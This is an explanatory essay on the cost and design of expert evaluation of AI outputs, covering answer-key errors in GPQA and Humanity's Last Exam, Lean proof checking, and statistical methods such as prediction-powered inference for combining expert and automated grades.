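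Automated grading can also be expensive. Hwang and colleagues tried several models as graders, but ran GPT-5 with reasoning on only half the questions because of the cost.

Professional work can take longer to compare than research reports. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on tasks from many occupations, had experts from the relevant occupation rank two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, and write detailed reasons for their choices. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so making one comparison for each of the 220 tasks in the public set would take more than 220 hours. At $31 an hour, that would cost at least $6,800, and many professionals charge far more.

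OpenAI also trained an automated grader for these comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Using the grader would save an evaluator more than an hour per comparison, with slightly lower agreement. But the gap in agreement could be wider when the systems being compared are similar in quality, as it was for the research reports.

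### Paying for a reliable answer key

Another way to save money is to pay experts once to write questions with short, fixed answers. A machine can then grade every new system cheaply, provided the answer key is right. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known sets of expert questions, show how much the quality of the answer key depends on how experts check it.

GPQA has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports how well people who hadn't written the questions could answer them. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average. Random guessing would give 25%, so if these people guessed whenever they didn't know, they found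 the right answer to only about 12% of the questions. Half an hour of searching was therefore a poor substitute for expertise, and one such attempt at every question would take more than 224 hours in total.

GPQA Diamond contains only the 198 questions that most of the outsiders got wrong and that, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), both expert validators answered correctly. A wrong answer in the key survives this check only if both validators make the same mistake as the question's author. The check is expensive because the evaluator pays for 448 questions and keeps fewer than half.

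*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions from more than a hundred subjects. It describes a prize fund of $500,000 for the best questions, equivalent to $200 per question in the final set. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The organisers' selection method made errors in the answer key more likely. They accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it, and a question with a wrong official answer passes this test easily because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The organisers logged about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 (19%) went on to human review. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong official answer and the models never gave that answer, these would make up about 16%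 of the questions that reached the reviewers.

Three groups later re-checked the questions. Phan and colleagues had experts audit samples of the exam and let the people who wrote disputed questions reply. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, compared the biology and chemistry answers with published literature, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then reviewed all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*, a project at the technology company Alibaba.

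| Who checked | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Sample of 300 | Experts disputed 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disputed about 18% |
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 27% kept, 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

One of FutureHouse's examples is a question about how long a single-dose ampoule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert concluded from the US pharmacy standard that the one-hour limit applies to vials, and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. Slides on a government website could give the impression that one hour is correct, so a reviewer with five minutes might well have found them and approved the answer.

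Some of the difference between 18% and 29% comes from how many experts had to object. When Phan and colleagues counted every question that at least one reviewer disputed, their figure rose from 18% to 25%. The full process therefore cleared more than a quarter of the disputed questions. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an essential source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others missed. Paying for more reviewers can reduce false alarms as well as catch more errors.

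Zhai and colleagues' process was the most thorough. Outside experts screened each question, and internal experts made a first decision. If a question needed repair, two more teams independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose the final version. Even so, 689 questions remained uncertain, some because experts still disagreed and others because the project lacked the specialist knowledge needed to settle them.

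Zhai and colleagues revised 46% of the question set, but not all of those questions had wrong answers, because some revisions changed only the explanation. Their test results allow a better estimate of the share that did. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 percentage points on questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 10 points on the full set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the set, though some of those changes may have been minor. Experts made the final decisions, but language models helped find faults and propose corrections, so some corrections may favour the answers that models tend to give.

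Correcting the answer key raised seven models' scores by about 8 to 12 points but didn't change their order. A flawed key can therefore be good enough for ranking systems but give a misleading measure of each one's accuracy.

Long explanations contained more errors than short answers. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first round of checks, more than 92% of the problem statements were sound and about 60% of the final answers were valid, but 66% of the worked solutions were invalid. Someone who checked only the final answers would have missed many of these errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that accurately labelling errors in long reasoning is slow and expensive, which is one reason researchers often settle for marking a whole solution right or wrong.

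Questions that take little time or money to grade also become less useful as AI systems improve. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes GPQA as clearly saturated: the best models now score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. Epoch AI recommends harder kinds of test, including tasks whose results are difficult to grade, but warns that these take more time and money to create. One way to limit the expense is to use judges who are already grading people's answers to the same questions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions.

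### When a computer checks the proof

In mathematics, a computer can do much of the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. The program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and what the author has already proved. Authors can mark an unfinished step with a placeholder, but a short command lists any placeholders or extra assumptions in the proof. Checking a Lean proof therefore takes computer time but almost none of an expert's time. By comparison, the mathematicians who marked AI-written university proofs for Gonzalez and colleagues spent an average of at least 44 minutes on each one.

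The difference matters more when AI systems produce proofs in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to the news site Retraction Watch. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians.

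That leaves about 400 manuscripts whose proofs people have to read. Reading them at a rate of one per working day, which is quick for research mathematics, would take one mathematician more than a year and a half. A sign error is easy to miss in a long calculation, but Lean would reject the step where it occurred. The three withdrawals can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts carefully in a day.

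Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal theorem is the one that the manuscript describes. The twin prime conjecture, for example, states that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose an author writes the formal version like this:

> For every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *N*, that differ by at most 2.

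A reader will probably assume that *p* and *q* are different numbers, but the statement doesn't require it. The author can choose any prime greater than *N* and use it as both *p* and *q*, since a number differs from itself by 0. This proves only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement closely would notice that it wasn't the twin prime conjecture.

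Reading a formal theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof, especially if the statement relies on definitions from Lean's shared library, which many mathematicians already use. New definitions take longer to check because a mistake in one can make the theorem trivial. The reader also has to compare the formal theorem with the manuscript's prose. An abstract that leaves out one of the theorem's conditions misleads readers in the same way as medical advice that applies the results of a trial of severe cases to all adults.

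Lean also can't determine whether a result matters. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts report progress on a problem without solving it. A specialist has to judge whether the progress is substantial or follows easily from earlier work, and search the literature in case someone has already proved the result. If this took an hour per manuscript, the whole release would need about 720 hours of specialists' time, even if every proof came with Lean code.

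## Ways of combining experts with automated graders

When experts can't read every answer, the people running an evaluation have to decide which work most needs them. Experts can write a rubric for an automated grader to apply, review the answers it scores with the least confidence, grade a random sample to correct its scores, or judge criticisms it drafts. These designs miss different errors. The most worrying is a bad answer that the grader passes with high confidence, because often nobody looks at it again.

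To compare the designs, suppose a hypothetical system writes 1,000 long answers, and experts would call 727 of them good. Suppose also that an automated grader passes 95% of the good answers and fails 60% of the bad ones.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine passes | 691 | 109 | 800 |
| Machine fails | 36 | 164 | 200 |
| Total | 727 | 273 | 1,000 |

The evaluators know only that the machine passed 800 answers and failed 200. To fill in the rest of the table, experts would have to grade all 1,000 answers, which would take 250 hours at 15 minutes each.

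### Experts write the rubric and a machine applies it

This design needs experts only once, before grading begins, so it suits a benchmark that will be used to test many systems. It is weak at catching errors that no criterion covers, such as most of the planted wrong doses.

Experts may not have to write the rubric from scratch. Hwang and colleagues had five experts rank three rubrics for each of 25 questions. People wrote one, a language model wrote another from its own knowledge, and the third combined points that a model had extracted from a pool of reports. In paired comparisons, the pooled rubric won 70% of the time, the model's own rubric 40% and the human-written one 28%. The experts judged how well each rubric covered the important content and how usable it was. These criteria may favour longer lists, and the study didn't test which rubric produced better grades. A rubric built from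 reports also can't include a point that every report missed.

Evaluators could let a model draft the rubric and have an expert correct it. But when models reviewed answer keys in the experiments described earlier, they flagged wrong entries far more often than missing ones. If experts also tend to overlook omissions, they should list the essential points themselves before seeing the draft.

### Experts review the doubtful cases

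The simplest way to screen answers is to have experts recheck everything the automated grader fails. In the example, this would take 50 hours and recover 36 good answers, but all 109 bad answers that the grader passed would still get through. This method makes sense when failing a good answer does the most harm, as it did for conference authors whose genuine references a checker had flagged, but it does not stop bad medical advice from reaching patients.

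Evaluators can instead use the grader's confidence to choose which passes experts review. Suppose experts review the 200 passes with the lowest confidence, and these include half of the bad ones. The experts would find about 55 bad answers, but another 54 would remain among the 600 passes that nobody reads. The success of this screening depends on how well low confidence predicts errors. It may fail when the grader and the writer share a misconception, or when an answer omits something the grader has no cue to check for.

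*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict these errors directly. On about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, GPT-5.2 matched the human preference 68% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 would agree with people, so that they could filter out the other comparisons. Evaluators of technical answers could use a similar classifier to decide what to send to experts. But they would need to train it on expert grades, including grades for answers that the automated grader had confidently passed.

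If evaluators drop the answers that the automated grader is unsure about, a system that does badly on difficult questions may look better than it is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) warn in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that letting a grader abstain can introduce this kind of bias. Sending those answers to experts avoids the problem but doesn't correct the errors that the grader makes with confidence.

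Evaluators cannot assume that the machine's error rate on doubtful answers is the same on the others. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on combining human and machine grades assumes random or otherwise fixed sampling, though some newer methods use earlier results to choose cases.

As a precaution, experts can also grade a random sample of the confident passes. In the example, a sample of 60 from the 600 unread passes would contain about five bad answers. If the experts found none, the evaluators could be fairly sure that fewer than 5% of the confident passes were bad, because at a 5% rate, a sample of 60 would include at least one bad answer about 95% of the time.

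### Correcting the machine's pass rate

Evaluators can estimate a system's average quality without finding every bad answer. They can have experts grade a random sample, measure the automated grader's error rates on it, and use those rates to adjust the overall pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published a formula for this adjustment in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated graders.

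Let θ be the true share of good answers and *p* the machine's pass rate. The machine passes a share *a* of the good answers and fails a share *b* of the bad ones. Its passes are made up of good answers that it passed correctly and bad ones that it passed by mistake:

*p* = θ*a* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (*p* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

In the example, this is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.40 / 0.55, which is about 73%.

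The raw pass rate of 80% is therefore about seven points too high, but the error varies by system. With this grader, the raw rate is too high for any system with fewer than 89% good answers and too low for any better one. The grader also makes systems look more alike than they are. Systems with 60% and 80% good answers would have pass rates of 73% and 84%, a gap of 11 points instead of 20.

The denominator, 0.55 here, measures how well the grader separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the measured error rates. If the experts estimated from their sample that the grader fails 50% of bad answers instead of 60%, the corrected estimate would fall from 73% to 67%. A mistake of that size is quite likely with a sample of 100, which would contain only about 27 bad answers.

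This correction lets evaluators measure the error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when a new batch has a different share of good answers, as long as the machine still passes the same share of good answers and fails the same share of bad ones.

That condition often fails when the new batch comes from another system. Suppose a second system also gives 727 good answers, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so the grader fails only 40% of its bad answers. The second system's pass rate would be 85%. Correcting it with the grader's error rates on the first system would give 83%, making the two systems appear ten points apart even though they are equally good.

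Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on biology questions from a multiple-choice benchmark. For the grader Mistral Large, the denominator was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the worse one appear clearly better. Fiedler recommends measuring the rates separately for each model before relying on shared ones, but this gives up much of the saving. A grader's accuracy can also vary within a set of answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that this can bias the results, and proposes a version that allows error rates to differ between groups of answers.

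### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the machine's average without estimating its two error rates:

estimate = machine's mean on all answers + mean of (expert's grade − machine's grade) on the sample

Suppose experts grade a random 200 of the 1,000 answers and pass 146, while the machine passed 161 of the same 200. The machine passed 15 more than the experts, or 7.5% of the sample, so we subtract 7.5 points from its 80% pass rate on all 1,000 answers and estimate that 72.5% would pass. As long as the sample is random, this method is right on average, however biased the machine is.

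A refined version gives the machine's grades a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' mean on the sample + λ × (machine's mean on all answers − machine's mean on the sample)

With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the experts' grades, and a weight of 1 gives the simpler formula. The best weight depends on how strongly the experts' and machine's grades are correlated. In the example, the best weight is about 0.68 if the machine grades far more answers than the experts do. The machine passed 80.5% of the answers in the sample of 200 and 80% overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than average. The formula therefore lowers the experts' estimate of the pass rate from 73% to 72.7%.

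The adjustment is small, but the machine's grades also make the estimate more precise. With the best weight and many machine grades, the estimate's variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance from expert grades alone, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' and the machine's grades. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the number of expert grades needed for a given precision falls in about the same proportion.

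| Correlation between expert and machine | Expert grades saved |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

In the example, the correlation is 0.61, which reduces the number of expert grades needed by 37.5%, from 200 without the machine's help to 125 with it. Kendall's tau can't be used in this formula, so the tau of 0.25 that Hwang and colleagues found for single research reports doesn't imply a 6% reduction.

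The next table uses the example's error rates to compare the methods when experts grade 200 randomly chosen answers and the machine grades a very large number.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Experts' grades alone | ±6.2 points |
| Pass-rate correction | ±8.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±5.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±4.9 points |

Here the pass-rate correction is worse than using the experts' grades alone. It uses those grades only to measure the machine's error rates, and ignores the direct evidence from the share of answers the experts passed. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has lower variance than the pass-rate correction when both use a random sample of the answers under test.

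Lee and colleagues also compared their correction with human grading alone. They tested seven automated graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers. None of the seven was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Their formula implies that a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be at least about 85% accurate for the correction to beat human grading alone.

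*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested prediction-powered inference on six sets of machine translations already scored by people. The researchers repeatedly hid most of the human scores and tried to recover the true differences between systems. With one automated grader's scores alone, the 95% confidence intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone. Translations are much shorter than technical reports, so the gain may differ for reports. The usual test was also unreliable with small samples.

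Comparisons between two systems are more precise when both systems answer the same questions and experts grade both answers, because the effects of question difficulty partly cancel out. In the translation data, using different questions for each system raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With shared questions, the saving depends on the correlation between the experts' score differences and the machine's. This correlation can be low for two similar systems even if the machine can separate good answers from terrible ones.

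A corrected average doesn't identify any of the 109 bad passes. The correction also uses the experts' grades as its standard, so any error that experts routinely miss stays in the result.

### Why a weak grader can at best halve the expert work

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how far any correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert grades needed. If the automated grader is right at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system under test gives good answers, the squared correlation can't exceed one half. The automated grader can then at best halve the number of expert grades needed, however many answers it grades.

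A grader that passed every answer would agree with the experts exactly as often as the system was right. The theorem therefore covers graders that agree with the experts no more often than a grader that passes everything. Such a grader can still provide a limited amount of information, because the answers it fails may be more likely to be bad.

The grader in the example agrees with experts on 85% of answers, and only 73% of the answers are good, so the theorem doesn't apply. If developers improved the system until 95% of its answers were good, and the grader's error rates stayed the same, the grader would agree with experts on 93% of answers. That is less than 95%, so the limit would apply. The actual saving would fall from 37.5% to about 20%, which means the same grader becomes less useful as the system improves.

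The proof assumes that each answer gets a pass or a fail, that the experts' grades count as the truth, and that the experts grade a random sample. It also assumes that the method gives the right estimate on average and uses only the grades, not the text of the questions or answers. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the grader gives probabilities instead of verdicts. Choosing the sample differently can help, for instance by dividing the answers into groups and sampling from each, but in the researchers' tests of leading models this rarely saved more than half of the expert grading compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups.

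The limit also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. If judging is easier, the grader may make fewer errors than the system, and the limit loosens. A grader with half as many errors as the system could in principle cut the expert work to a quarter. A good rubric or reference answer may make such a grader possible.

In practice, the savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues tested 2024 models as graders on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons. The possible saving stayed below half except when a leading model graded a much weaker one. Today's graders are far better, but so are the systems they grade, and the theorem depends on the difference between the two.

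A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that an automated grader will save experts any work. If 95% of answers are good and a grader passes a random 95% of all answers, it will agree with the experts 90.5% of the time but save them no work. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A grader with 85% agreement could put a system's score up to 15 points too high or too low, so without a correction it can reliably rank two systems only if they are more than 30 points apart.

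### Experts judge criticisms that a machine drafts

A machine can also write criticisms of each answer for an expert to accept or reject. This could help when the expert has confidently passed an answer, because a criticism gives them a specific reason to look again.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models found more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The models also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that people had rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code.

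The models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Teams of people and models found about as many bugs as the models alone but reported fewer false ones, so the human reviewers seem to have contributed mainly by rejecting false criticisms. If that holds for long technical answers, an error that the automated grader misses will usually get past the expert too.

Having an expert judge an automated grader's criticisms saves time only if most of them are sound. The web-based fact-checker in the planted-error experiments would have raised about 18 flags on a flawed answer, only one of them for the planted error. At three minutes per flag, an expert would need 54 minutes to review them, compared with 15 minutes to grade the whole answer. Evaluators could ask for only the one or two most serious criticisms, but that might leave out the one that matters.

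The form of a grader's criticism affects how much time it saves an expert. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The paper suggests that this is why earlier experiments with explanations had such mixed results, and argues that most tasks don't allow easy verification however good the explanation is. An expert could quickly check the criticism "Smith enrolled only severe cases" if it came with the relevant sentence from the paper, but would have to review the evidence to check "The answer overstates the evidence", which may be equally true.

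In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people as weighing the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit. They had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the advice easy to check. A medical claim can be harder to check than a maze route, which anyone can trace, because the claim may depend on papers that the grader hasn't read.

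*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a newer test with chatbot answers. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since readers can check a source, while an explanation may only make the answer more persuasive.

### When experts defer to the machine

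Experts who see an automated grader's verdict may adopt it without checking. Hwang and colleagues examined this in a follow-up to their study of research reports. They chose 20 reports on which the experts and the grader had disagreed strongly, and highlighted 151 disagreements about whether a passage was relevant to the question. The experts saw the grader's reasons where available, and could keep their own judgment, switch to the grader's, or call the difference subjective.

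Both near-experts on the topic and deep experts, who judged answers to their own questions, kept their original judgment in only 15% to 17% of cases. Near-experts switched to the machine's judgment significantly more often than deep experts, who more often called the difference subjective. The near-experts also took part as deep experts, so this contrast probably reflects knowledge of the topic more than differences between people.

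The study can't show whether switching made the judgments better or worse, because it had no independent standard of relevance. Reading the machine's reasons may have helped near-experts notice details they had missed. The significance test also seems to treat all 151 disagreements as independent, although they came from only a few experts and 20 reports, so the evidence is weaker than the test suggests.

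Even so, the result suggests a risk in any design where experts review machine verdicts. The more an evaluation relies on experts from outside the exact topic, the more their final grades may repeat the machine's, which would raise agreement between the two even if accuracy didn't improve. Experts should therefore record a grade before they see the machine's verdict or criticisms, and evaluators should keep both that grade and the revised one. Evaluators could also mix in a few criticisms known to be false to measure how often experts accept them.

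### An illustrative division of 40 expert hours

Suppose evaluators have 40 hours of expert time for the 1,000 answers in the example. They want to estimate the share of good answers and find as many wrongly passed answers as possible. The illustrative allocation below assumes that an expert takes 15 minutes to grade an answer and three minutes to judge a criticism.

| Task | Hours | What experts complete |
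|---|---|---|
| Write and test one rubric for the most dangerous errors | 6 | One shared rubric |
| Grade a random sample without seeing the machine's verdicts | 20 | 80 answers |
| Have a second expert grade part of that sample | 4 | 16 answers |
| Review the passes with the lowest confidence | 6 | 24 answers |
| Judge the most serious criticism of other passes | 4 | 80 criticisms |

Half the time goes to the random sample because only that sample can correct the average. With prediction-powered inference, the 80 grades would give the share of good answers to within about 8 points, compared with about 10 from the experts' grades alone. This calculation has to exclude the low-confidence passes and the criticised answers because the evaluators didn't choose them at random. The 16 second grades are too few to measure agreement between experts precisely, but they could reveal a criterion that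 the experts interpret differently.

The random sample would also contain about 9 of the 109 bad passes. If half of the 24 low-confidence passes were bad, and a quarter of the 80 criticisms exposed a bad pass, the experts would find another 32. That would bring the total to about 41, if none came up twice, and leave about 68 unfound. If the experts instead spent all 40 hours on a random sample of 160 answers, the margin of error would fall to about 6 points, but they would find only about 17 bad passes.

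To compare two systems, the evaluators should spend much less time on low-confidence passes and criticisms. If they kept the six hours for the rubric and used the other 34 for blind grading, the experts could grade both systems' answers to the same 68 questions.
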